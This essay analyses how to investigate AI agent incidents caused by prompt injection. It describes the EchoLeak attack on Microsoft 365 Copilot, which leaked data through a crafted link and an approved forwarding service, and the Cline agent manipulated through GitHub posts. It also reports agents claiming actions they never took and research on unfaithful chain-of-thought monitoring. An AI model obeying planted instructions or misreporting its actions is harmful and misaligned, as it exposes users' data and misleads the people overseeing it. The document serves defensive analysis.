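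Another objection is that a model selects among actions much as an operator does, whereas a lever does the same thing whoever pulls it. In the same experiment, both models sent a reply in over 97% of cases when the user had authorized one, so their behavior depended at least partly on what they read. The argument also seems to apply equally to nurses, whose conduct results in part from a school, a rota and a hiring policy that other people chose, yet few people conclude that nurses never make errors. Developers control far more about a model than a nursing school controls about a nurse, but that is a difference of degree.

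Defenders of the argument can reply that a model's unpredictability is a known property, so designers should allow for it. Builders use thicker beams because they cannot see every knot inside the wood. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents by comparing them to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so software caps the refunds and flags likely phishing emails. A company that let an agent issue unlimited refunds would have made a design error, even if nobody could have predicted the particular lie.

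This is a good reply, but it shifts the fault to the deployer's decision about what the agent may do, and that decision is an error only if it allowed too much. Suppose the company caps refunds at $50 and budgets for a few thousand dollars a year in losses to dishonest customers. When the agent pays one of them, it has misjudged the customer, but the people who designed the system may all have done their jobs well. So "always" is too strong. The argument does show that a model's misjudgment cannot fully explain a serious loss, because somebody decided how much would depend on the model's judgment.

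### Who is the substitute?

The substitution test needs a comparable operator. For a model, an investigator can choose at least three kinds, and they can give different verdicts.

The easiest comparison to arrange is another run of the same model. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so an identical context can lead to different actions. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, including against the models they had originally beaten, and many did not work the second time. Against the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again. If the model repeats the action in most runs, the action was typical of it, not a fluke. This cannot excuse the model, though, because a second run is more like the same nurse on another night than like a different nurse. A low repeat rate isn't very reassuring. If an email has a 1% chance of working each time, and the attempts are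 independent, a hundred copies have a 63% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The best current model is a better substitute for judging whether the deployer could have bought something safer. In the competition, whether a safer model was available depended heavily on the attack. None of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked in 44% to 81% of tries on each of the other models. A company whose agent was manipulated by an attack like those sampled from Qwen3 VL could therefore have avoided the harm by choosing a different model, but it would have had little to gain by switching if the attack also worked on Opus 4.5.

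There may also be no single best model. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a simulated fraudster talk to agents that controlled payment and messaging apps. On the Chinese-language tasks, the fraudster obtained money or sensitive information from GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases and from Opus 4.6 in 35.0%. When the fraudster also used prompt injection, GPT-6 did worse, at 42.5% compared with 15.6% for Opus 4.6. The investigator therefore has to compare models on the same kind of attack rather than use an overall ranking.

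When most people say that an agent should have known better, they are comparing it with a careful human. Reviewers of *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) asked for a comparison with humans. Dark patterns are deceptive website designs, such as a preselected expensive option, and the reviewers thought the agents' weakness might be less concerning if people fell for them about as often. The researchers agreed that a human baseline would help but left it for later, because it would require a representative group of participants and a study that did not make them suspicious.

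Two other teams did test people, and they reached different conclusions about whether agents are easier to manipulate. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns steered people in 31% of tasks and agents in roughly 60% to 79%. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided the deceptive designs 67.5% of the time and the best agent 68.3%. People fell for the designs about a third of the time in both studies, but the agents' results differed. The designs steered GPT-5, which both teams tested, in 71% of tasks in *DECEPTICON* but in only about 32% in *SusBench*. The studies used different websites and different software around the model, so there may be no fixed gap between GPT-5 and people for an investigator to cite.

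These participants were also ordinary users, and not especially careful ones. Dark patterns target people, whereas a command addressed to AI assistants would fool very few human readers. The reviewers' inference is risky even where people and agents do equally badly, because different people make somewhat different mistakes, while thousands of companies may use the same model. An email that manipulates one company's agent may therefore work on many of the others.

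Suppose an investigator replays the payroll email. The company's model sends the salary file in 40 runs out of 100, the best available model never sends it, and 20 experienced payroll assistants all refuse. The reruns show that the leak was not a fluke and give the developer something to fix. The comparison with the best model raises the question of whether the company should have bought a different one, and the comparison with humans raises the question of whether it should have given this job to an agent at all. If the best model had also sent the file 40 times, the company's choice of model would look fine, but its decision to use an agent would look worse.

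### Three hard cases

Obeying a crude planted command is the easiest case to call agent error. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarize a web page that contained a blunt order to upload a secret file. Most of the models obeyed in 0% to 2% of runs, and one small model in 26%. If a deployed agent obeys such an order today, the departure claim is plainly true. The agent also fails the substitution test against every model in the study, since even the weakest ignored the order in most runs. Replacing the model would probably have prevented the harm.

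However, the verdict depends on when the attack happened. OpenAI says early models would often follow such commands because nothing in their training had prepared them for hostile web pages, so an agent that obeyed one in 2023 might have passed the test. A new model may also be a narrow remedy. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist mostly because they have memorized familiar attacks. If so, a new model will stop this command but may not stop an unfamiliar one.

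The email that OpenAI published in March 2026 is a harder case. Outside researchers had reported it to the company in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. It reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, with a short list of tasks. One task is to submit an employee's name and address to what the email presents as a compliance system, with an assurance that the assistant has authorization. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the assistant to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source on the new employee process.

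The assistant broke the rule about outside text, but its user had practically told it to look for emails like this one. Another run of the same model would have been as likely to refuse as to comply, so the test is inconclusive. That 50% rate applies to one email with one user request, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials or any results for other models or for people. A careful human might have found the request odd and called the personnel department, which the assistant may have had no way to do. The case for blaming the model is very weak, since nothing in the user's request or the email distinguished the runs that failed from those that didn't. Possible remedies include a better model and a confirmation step before the assistant sends personal data.

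In the hardest case, no step looks wrong by itself. An agent puts a document somewhere convenient and later gives an outsider access to that place in response to a separate, equally ordinary request. *STAC* (2025), which describes a way to test agents for this weakness, defines it as a sequence of individually benign actions with a harmful outcome. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that such steps are difficult to detect because each appears harmless in isolation. The same can happen with messages between agents, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 papers, recommends monitoring agents together instead of one at a time.

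Whether the agent departed from what its deployer meant depends on how the deployer framed the rule. The agent kept the rule if it concerned single actions, but if it required the document to stay inside the company, the agent broke it without taking any step that an investigator could call the error. The substitution test has the same problem. Almost any model or person would have taken each step on its own, but a person who remembered the earlier step might have stopped at the later one, which a model whose context no longer included the earlier step could not have done. The most promising remedy is therefore a check by something with access to the whole sequence, which may not be the model.

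### What local rationality can mean for a model

An investigator can ask why a model's action made sense at the time without deciding whether models know or want anything. The practical questions are what was in the model's context, what its instructions were, and what it could check.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show why an agent's ability to check claims matters. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. If the agent cannot verify the approval, it will act equally often whether the approval is real or an attacker made it up, because it sees the same words in both cases. An agent that acts on half of these emails will carry out half of the attacks and ignore half of the genuine approvals. If its developer retrains it to act on only 10%, it will carry out 10% of the attacks and ignore 90% of the genuine approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian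 do not prove that there are always situations that look the same to the agent. In this example, the two cases would no longer look the same if the agent could look up the approval in the finance system.

What the agent has already seen also affects whether it complies. In another of their experiments, a user let an agent act on a colleague's requests for one kind of task, and the colleague then asked for something outside that scope. Three leading models complied in 30% to 36% of cases when the out-of-scope request was the first they saw. When it came after a series of legitimate requests, one model complied in 7% of cases and the other two in about 24%. A new employee might have similar trouble judging what the job includes on the first day.

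Ye and colleagues offer a lower-level explanation. Developers label each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from a model's internal activations, then gave four open models text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label. On average, the classifier gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text was user text, depending on the model. They then tried 1,000 planted commands on an agent. The commands rated least likely to be user text succeeded 2% of the time, while those rated most likely succeeded 70% of the time.

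On this account, a manipulated agent may be treating a stranger's words as it should treat its user's. This is close to the case of the copilot who pulled the wrong lever believing it was the flap lever. However, the evidence comes from models of modest size, and the largest commercial models may differ.

### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. For an investigator, this looks like the closest thing to an operator's own account. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) rates it as currently the most informative signal for monitoring models.

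A model's reasoning can be very useful to an investigator. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning on two versions of an email. In the plain version, the model flagged the claim of authorization as a prompt injection. After an automated attacker revised the email, the model described the same authorization as something the user had "explicitly stated". An investigator who read the second passage would know that the model mistook the attacker's words for the user's, rather than noticing the risk and going ahead anyway.

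But the reasoning often leaves out what influenced the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes tests by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues concluded that reading the chain of thought can flag unwanted behavior but cannot rule it out.

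The omissions are worse for text that arrives through tools, which is how injected content reaches an agent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models by placing the same clues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings, in either the user's message or a tool's output. When an answer followed the clue, every model was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The clues were preferences, not attacks, so the figures for injected commands could be different.

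The reasoning can also be false. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small model for a haiku about a quark while planting the concept "antibiotic" in its internal state. The model wrote in its reasoning that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, but the user had not. An attacker who can only send an email cannot plant a concept this way, but the example shows that a fluent, specific explanation may be made up.

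An investigator should also check every action an agent tells other people it has taken against the log of tool calls. He and colleagues counted cases in which an agent claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool for it. They found 195 such cases for Opus 4.6 across the 160 Chinese tasks and 54 for GPT-6.

There is some reason to trust an agent's reasoning more than its other statements. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide something there on purpose. This may not last. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill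 and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are already weakening.

An investigator can test a model's explanation in a way they can't test a nurse's. If the reasoning points to one sentence in an email, the investigator can delete that sentence and run the model again many times. If the model then sends the file much less often, the sentence was a cause of the leak. The same test works for sentences the reasoning didn't mention. It requires the exact version of the model, its settings and the complete logs.

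## One incident analyzed both ways: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could have made Copilot leak confidential files by sending an employee one email. Researchers found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, and there is no sign that an attacker ever used it. The public record shows which defenses failed, in enough detail to analyze the case as both agent error and system failure.

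### What the researchers found

The researchers worked for Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that they spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. They found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft's Security Response Center. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and took about five months in all to repair the flaw. Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing its findings on June 11. The flaw's catalog number is CVE-2025-32711.

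Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Its disclosure added that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft still rated the flaw critical and described it as "AI command injection in M365 Copilot".

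In an attack, the outsider's email would sit in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot would search everything the employee could open and bring the email into its context along with internal files. Following the email's instructions, the model would write an answer with confidential data inside a web address. The program displaying the answer would automatically contact that address, sending the data to the attacker. The employee would not have clicked on anything, and nothing in the answer would refer to the email.

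Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three defenses that should have prevented this:

- A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, screened incoming material for injected instructions. It did not flag the email.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognized one way of writing a link but missed another.
- The browser loaded content only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft service that could fetch outside pages was, and it would have passed the data on.

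Copilot could not send email on its own, so removing the sending tool would not have helped here, though it would have stopped the payroll leak.

Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information, much of it Aim's own account, and did not reproduce the attack.

### The person-approach finding

An investigator who took the person approach might write something like this:

> Copilot received a question from an employee and an email from a stranger. It followed the stranger's instructions and put confidential data where an outsider could collect it. Microsoft intended Copilot to treat emails as information, not instructions. The leak happened because the model failed to distinguish between them. Microsoft should retrain the model on emails like this one and add a warning about outside mail to its system prompt.

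The last act before the leak was the browser's request for the web address, but nobody would blame a browser for loading a page, so the inquiry stops at the last act that looks like a decision.

Most of the finding is correct. The model departed from what its developer intended, and if it had ignored the email, the attack would have failed even with every filter switched off. But the attack would also have failed if any one of the classifier, the link filter or the browser's list had worked, so this is not a reason to single out the model.

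The finding also does poorly on the substitution test. On the day of the disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that EchoLeak was an extended variant of attacks that hide stolen data in a link, which had already been seen in a dozen different products (Willison, 2025). A comparable assistant would therefore probably have been vulnerable too. This is weak evidence, because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail. Rerunning the same email on Copilot and on other models would provide better evidence.

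### The same flaw analyzed with CAST

CAST starts with the loss and the constraint. No loss occurred, so the investigator names one that could have, such as an outsider obtaining a company's confidential data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes a candidate constraint from Aim's researchers, that an email from someone without privileges should not be able to "relate to privileged data" at all. Taken literally, this would stop Copilot from using a project file to draft a reply to a client. A looser constraint is that text from outside the company must never determine where internal data goes. The strict version leads to recommendations about what Copilot may read together, and the looser one to recommendations about how data can leave.

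Next comes the control structure. Microsoft's product team decides what Copilot retrieves and which filters surround it, and the Security Response Center passes on reports from outsiders. The customer's administrator sets permissions. The classifier, the model, the link filter and the browser's list act on each request, and the user asks the questions. The investigator then asks why each of them failed to enforce the constraint:

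- **The model** had to answer the employee's question from the material that Copilot retrieved. The email looked like ordinary business mail and arrived in the same context as the employee's own files.
- **The classifier** could catch blunt commands addressed to an AI. In Leveson's terms its process model, its picture of what an attack looks like, was too narrow.
- **The link filter and the browser's list** had to stop data from leaving. The filter's definition of a link was incomplete. The list treated a Microsoft address as a safe destination, although the service there could forward a request elsewhere.
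- **The product team** let Copilot draw on outside email and internal files for the same answer. This was useful, since an employee preparing for a meeting wants the client's emails and the project file together. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such leaks at several points.
- **The Security Response Center** had the report in January. Gruss said that it took time to involve the right teams and explain the flaw to them.
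- **The administrator** could limit which files an employee, and therefore Copilot, was able to open. But Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the default settings were vulnerable. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, which suggests that administrators did not have them before.
- **The user** controlled only the question. Copilot did not ask for approval or show that an outside email had influenced the answer, so the user had nothing to report.

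Looking at the structure as a whole, the investigator would notice that several parts worked as intended. Copilot retrieved an email the employee was allowed to read, the browser contacted an approved site, and the Microsoft service fetched the page it was asked for. That service had been harmless when it previewed links in Teams, but it let confidential data leak once a model that strangers could influence was writing the addresses it fetched. An investigator looking only for broken parts would find the classifier and the link filter but miss this interaction.

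The classifier and the link filter both tried to recognize suspicious content, so an attacker could keep revising until a version got through. The browser's list was stricter because it blocked everything Microsoft had not approved, but one approved entry was enough to defeat it. Willison traces the flaw to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. If he is right, removing any one of the three would stop the attack, while better recognition would only make it harder.

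Copilot should leave outside email out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it, and should show when an answer draws on outside sources. Reddy and Gujral recommend both. The program that displays answers should not contact outside addresses without permission, and no approved site should forward requests. Microsoft should also have a team ready to handle reports of this kind faster than the five months this one took.

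Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping Copilot away from outside mail may make it miss relevant information. They ran no experiments, so their assessment of which measures would stop which steps of the attack is theoretical. The most important part of a CAST analysis is explaining why the product team's decisions seemed right at the time, which an outsider can't do because only Microsoft knows. The client meeting is a plausible reason, but it is a guess.

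| | Person approach | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The model obeyed a stranger's email | Text from outside the company could determine where internal data went |
| Why | The model failed to tell information from instructions | Copilot combined outside mail with internal files, the filters recognized only some attacks, and an approved site forwarded requests |
| Where the inquiry stops | At the model's answer | At decisions that Microsoft or the customer can change |
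| Recommendations | Retrain the model; add a warning to the system prompt | Separate outside mail from internal data; block automatic requests to outside addresses; show users the sources; handle reports faster |
| Who must act | Whoever trains the model and writes its prompt | The product team, the Security Response Center and the customer's administrator |
| Sign of success | The model ignores similar emails | The data stays inside even when an email deceives the model |
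| Main weakness | The next email will be different | It costs some usefulness, and outsiders must guess at Microsoft's reasons |

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping some kinds of links and images from incoming outside mail, which changed the system rather than the model. In 2026, the ReLeak attacks showed that an email could still make Copilot leak private data, so the 2025 repair evidently did not enforce the constraint in general. A system change that blocks one route of attack can be as narrow as retraining a model on one email.

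### Three kinds of cause

The framework of Ezell and colleagues can include both sets of findings. They adapted it from methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an operator's unsafe act back to the organization's practices. It sorts the causes of an agent incident into three groups.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. They are how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it read. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realize that subscribers need to be billed repeatedly (understanding),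 build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm in the chain of causes, but Ezell and colleagues hold that these errors arise from system and contextual factors. They use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind. An investigator can therefore record what the model did wrong and still examine the factors that led to it.

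In their analysis of EchoLeak, the system factor is that Copilot's scaffolding detected neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor is that an attacker placed a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read. They suggest two possible cognitive errors. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. These errors call for different repairs. Clearer labels on outside text might help if the model could not tell whose words it was reading, but they would not help if it recognized the commands as malicious and still complied.

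Ezell and colleagues' analysis of EchoLeak has gaps where CAST is strongest. Their list of possible causes includes no organizational ones, so the five months Microsoft needed to fix the flaw have no obvious place in it. The analysis also doesn't mention excessive access, although elsewhere in the paper they cite Aim's findings to illustrate how an attacker can benefit when an agent has more access than its task requires. A company that read only the EchoLeak analysis would probably buy better filters, but if it also considered access, it might reduce what Copilot could reach as well.

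### The records an investigator needs

The framework is most useful for working out which records would confirm or rule out each possible cause. Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds:

- **Activity logs:** the system prompt, the user's prompts, the outside text that the agent read, the model's reasoning, and its answers and actions. They also want the inputs and outputs of every filter, with timestamps and identifiers.
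- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the model and the system, settings such as the random seed, descriptions of the training and the defenses, and a log of changes. In severe cases, investigators may also need access to the system itself to rerun the incident.
- **Tool records:** each tool's identity and version, what it allowed the agent to do, the instructions that came with it, how the agent gained access, what user data it held, its state before and after, and any errors.

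The public record on EchoLeak lacked most of the evidence needed to settle the question. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need detailed logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs, along with the model's reasoning and the documentation and change logs for the defenses and the patch. With the filter logs, for example, an investigator could see whether the classifier had rated the email as harmless or had come close to blocking it. Without Microsoft's own records, outsiders also cannot check its statement that the flaw affected no customers.

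Even the company may no longer have the logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers had agreements under which it kept none. The public learned of EchoLeak five months after Aim discovered it. If a company with a 30-day limit learned of an attack after the same delay, it would already have deleted the logs from the start of the attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that developers can extend when an investigation begins, with longer storage for riskier uses. But the logs contain the kind of private mail that an attacker would want, so they also suggest redacting logs in ordinary incident reports.

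### Searching the transcript for the decisive step

Complete logs take a long time to read. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators worked through 170 failed agent runs to find where each went wrong. They spent more than 20 minutes per run on average, and 62.5 hours in total. That pace is impractical for a company whose agents serve millions of people, so researchers are trying to automate the search.

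*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as finding the earliest step whose error causes the system to fail. Researchers score a method by its step accuracy, the share of runs in which it picks the right step. For systems with several agents, researchers also measure agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the method picks the right agent. Picking the right agent is easier than picking the right step, because one agent may take many steps.

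AgentRx, from Microsoft Research, first converts the logs into a common format. It then writes constraints based on the tools' specifications, any company policy and the run so far, and checks each step against the constraints that apply. For instance, if a shopping agent reports that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx recounts them from the shop's response. It logs every violation with the evidence. Finally, a language model uses this log to choose the critical failure step, which is the first failure from which the agent did not recover, and assign it to one of nine categories.

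Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced AgentRx with an earlier set of 115 annotated failures. AgentRx improved accuracy in locating the faulty step by 23.6 percentage points and in identifying the root cause by 22.9%, compared with simply prompting a model to find the fault. The announcement does not give the accuracy itself. On the larger set of 170 runs, Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work in locating the step.

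*DeFA* (2026) provides a baseline for judging improvements, using Who&When, another collection of failed runs. A method that examined the transcript step by step found the exact faulty step in 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the underlying model, and the responsible agent in 41% to 47%. It came within three steps of the fault in about 60%. Even a 75% relative improvement in finding the exact step would leave it wrong in more than half of the runs.

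Part of the difficulty is that experts can disagree about which step was decisive. In one run, Who&When's annotators marked an error that the agents recovered from by switching to a different tool. Barke and colleagues chose a later error because it was the only one the agents could not recover from. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids this dispute by creating its failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers planted one error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. They collected 12,326 failures this way. The method guarantees that each failure has a single decisive error, but natural failures are often messier. Among the runs that Barke and colleagues took from Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, 68% contained at least two failures.

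An EchoLeak attack might never reach such a tool, because Barke and colleagues look for the failure that prevented an agent from completing its task. Copilot could have leaked the data and still answered the employee's question well, in which case the company would have recorded the run as a success.

If someone submitted the transcript, AgentRx would probably flag the answer containing the web address. None of its nine categories covers manipulation by an attacker. The closest are failing to follow instructions and misinterpreting a tool's output. One category covers safety rules that blocked the agent, but none covers a safety rule that should have blocked it and didn't. The "System failure" category means that the agent had trouble connecting to a tool. AgentRx would therefore reach the same finding as the person approach, but faster and with the evidence attached.

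Most of the causes that CAST identified are outside the transcript. The data would have left when the browser contacted the address, after the model had finished. The transcript also wouldn't include the list of approved sites, the decision to combine outside mail with internal files, or the delay at Microsoft. A company that used a debugging tool as its accident investigation would therefore keep finding faults in the model, though these omissions aren't a defect in the tool.

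AgentRx could still help a systems investigation, because it can check any written rule. If a company's policy said that no answer may place internal data in an outside address, the tool could search thousands of runs for violations, including runs that nobody had considered failures. Investigators could then count the near misses that came before any harm. The tool would need some adaptation, because it was built for runs already known to have failed.

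### Cline: a case with affected users

Cline is a coding tool with millions of installations. In December 2025 its maker, also called Cline, set up an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude to sort the bug reports and requests posted on its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could give the agent something to read, and the agent could run commands. It had few permissions of its own on GitHub, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that released new versions every night. Someone who manipulated the agent could use those files to reach the release process and steal its publishing credentials.

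Security researcher Adnan Khan writes in *Clinejection* that he reported the weakness privately on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. He published it on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. That was too late to prevent the break-in, which *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* traces to a GitHub post of January 28 that copied the text of Khan's test.

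Cline also tried to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token, a kind of digital key, and left the exposed one active. On February 10 an anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On February 17 someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. That version remained available for about eight hours. According to the security company StepSecurity, it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026).

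The harm was modest. OpenClaw is not malicious, users could remove it, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. But the software was installed without users' consent, and an attacker could have used the same token to distribute something much worse.

Cline's explanation changed as it published more. Its security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised token and doesn't mention the agent. The postmortem gives a systems explanation that covers the agent's powers, the shared files, the report that went unanswered for over five weeks and the failed attempt to revoke the token. It explains the deletion error much as a CAST investigator would. Cline had checked a page that listed its active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear in that view, so the page showed none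 and confirmed Cline's mistaken process model.

Blaming Claude would have led to a weak remedy. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition, yet it followed the planted text in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project, though he doesn't say how many he ran. Cline's code had also inserted the title of each post directly into the agent's instructions, so a stranger's words reached the model as part of Cline's request.

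The agent had been gone for eight days when the unauthorized release happened, and no improvement to the model could have prevented the release. Revoking the right token would have prevented it. Acting on Khan's first report would have too, as Willison (2026) emphasizes, because the attacker would have found no agent to manipulate on January 28.

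## What awareness training does for people

A company that blames a manipulated agent will usually try to make the model more careful. Employers have long taken a similar approach with staff who fall for phishing, by giving them awareness training. Researchers have tested this training on tens of thousands of employees, and in the largest trials it helped very little or made things slightly worse.

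A phishing email typically tries to get an employee to click a link to a fake login page or a harmful download. Many employers run an annual course of videos and quizzes about such threats for all staff. Many also use embedded training, sending employees simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that reveals the test and explains how to spot the next phishing email. The idea is that people learn best from a real decision followed by immediate feedback. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends that medium and large healthcare organizations use both methods, with monthly simulations.

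### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center randomly divided its 19,789 full-time employees into five groups of about 3,950 and sent them a simulated phishing email in each of eight months between January and October 2023, using ten different emails in all. Employees who clicked saw only an error message if they were in the control group, and one of four lessons if they were in another group. Each lesson was either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and covered either phishing in general or the email the employee had just fallen for.

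Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This difference is statistically significant, but which email people received mattered far more. A notice about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy from 30.8%. Among 1,000 employees, training would prevent about 17 clicks, while replacing the password notice with the vacation notice would add about 290.

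A company that sent the vacation notice in January and the password notice in June would see its click rate fall sharply, and without an untrained control group it might credit the training. Ho and colleagues point out that several earlier studies reported falling click rates but had no such group.

A small reduction also helps less when the attacker needs only one click. If an attacker writes to 20 employees, and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If training lowers each employee's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

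The annual course was compulsory, so the researchers had no group that hadn't taken it. Instead, they compared employees by how long ago they had completed it. Those who had finished within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Taking the course once may have had a lasting benefit for everyone, but taking it recently made no measurable difference.

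In the most encouraging result, employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received such a lesson but never completed one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who finish an optional lesson may simply be more careful. Their one piece of evidence against this explanation is that employees who completed a fixed page did no better afterward than those who left it unfinished. However, completing the interactive lesson required answering every question, and fewer people did it, so those who finished may have been a more conscientious group. Only a trial that got a random selection of employees to finish the lesson could settle the question.

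The trial covered a single employer and counted only clicks, not whether people then entered a password. Seeing an error page may also have taught some of the control group to be suspicious, which would make the training look slightly less useful than it was.

### Other studies

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports a worse result from an earlier trial by researchers at ETH Zurich. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services each received eight simulated phishing emails. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one, though they did not have to read it. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in the untrained half, and took 27% more dangerous actions, such as submitting a password.

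The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack. But only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller follow-up by the Zurich group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). This time training slightly reduced later clicks, but no more than emails that only warned people of consequences if they failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

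Many studies have found larger benefits. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues that compared training in mindfulness with training in rules for spotting phishing. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a fake request for their university passwords than either the rules group or an untrained group. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) collects many small experiments with mixed results. A game improved performance in one, and a training video had no effect in another.

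The larger benefits are probably real for people who pay attention. Many of these experiments took place in laboratories with volunteers who had set time aside, and in one the participants trained for 15 minutes. The trials at San Diego and Zurich instead tested lessons that interrupted people's working day.

Training might lead employees to report suspicious emails sooner, a benefit that click rates may miss. Lain and colleagues gave staff a reporting button, and in five months employees' reports revealed 252 large phishing campaigns by real attackers. Ho and colleagues did not measure whether training makes people report more.

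### Why the effect is so small

Embedded training reaches few people at a time. In a typical month of the San Diego trial, only about 10% of employees clicked and so received the lesson. Employees who avoided one email often clicked a later one, and the share who had clicked at least once rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. By the end, the average employee had clicked, so most of those who clicked would pass the substitution test.

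Most people who received a lesson hardly looked at it. Employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of lesson, although software that blocks the page's timer may account for some of these. More than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. They completed repeat lessons about as often as first ones, so they were not simply tired of the exercises. Ho and colleagues think the likelier reason is that people treat security as secondary to the task at hand.

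Making the lesson compulsory may not help much. The annual course was compulsory, and employees can click through a course without learning much. Ho and colleagues also cite a study by Gordon and colleagues, in which a healthcare organization required intensive training for employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years. These employees still clicked more often than their colleagues afterward, though they might have done worse without the training.

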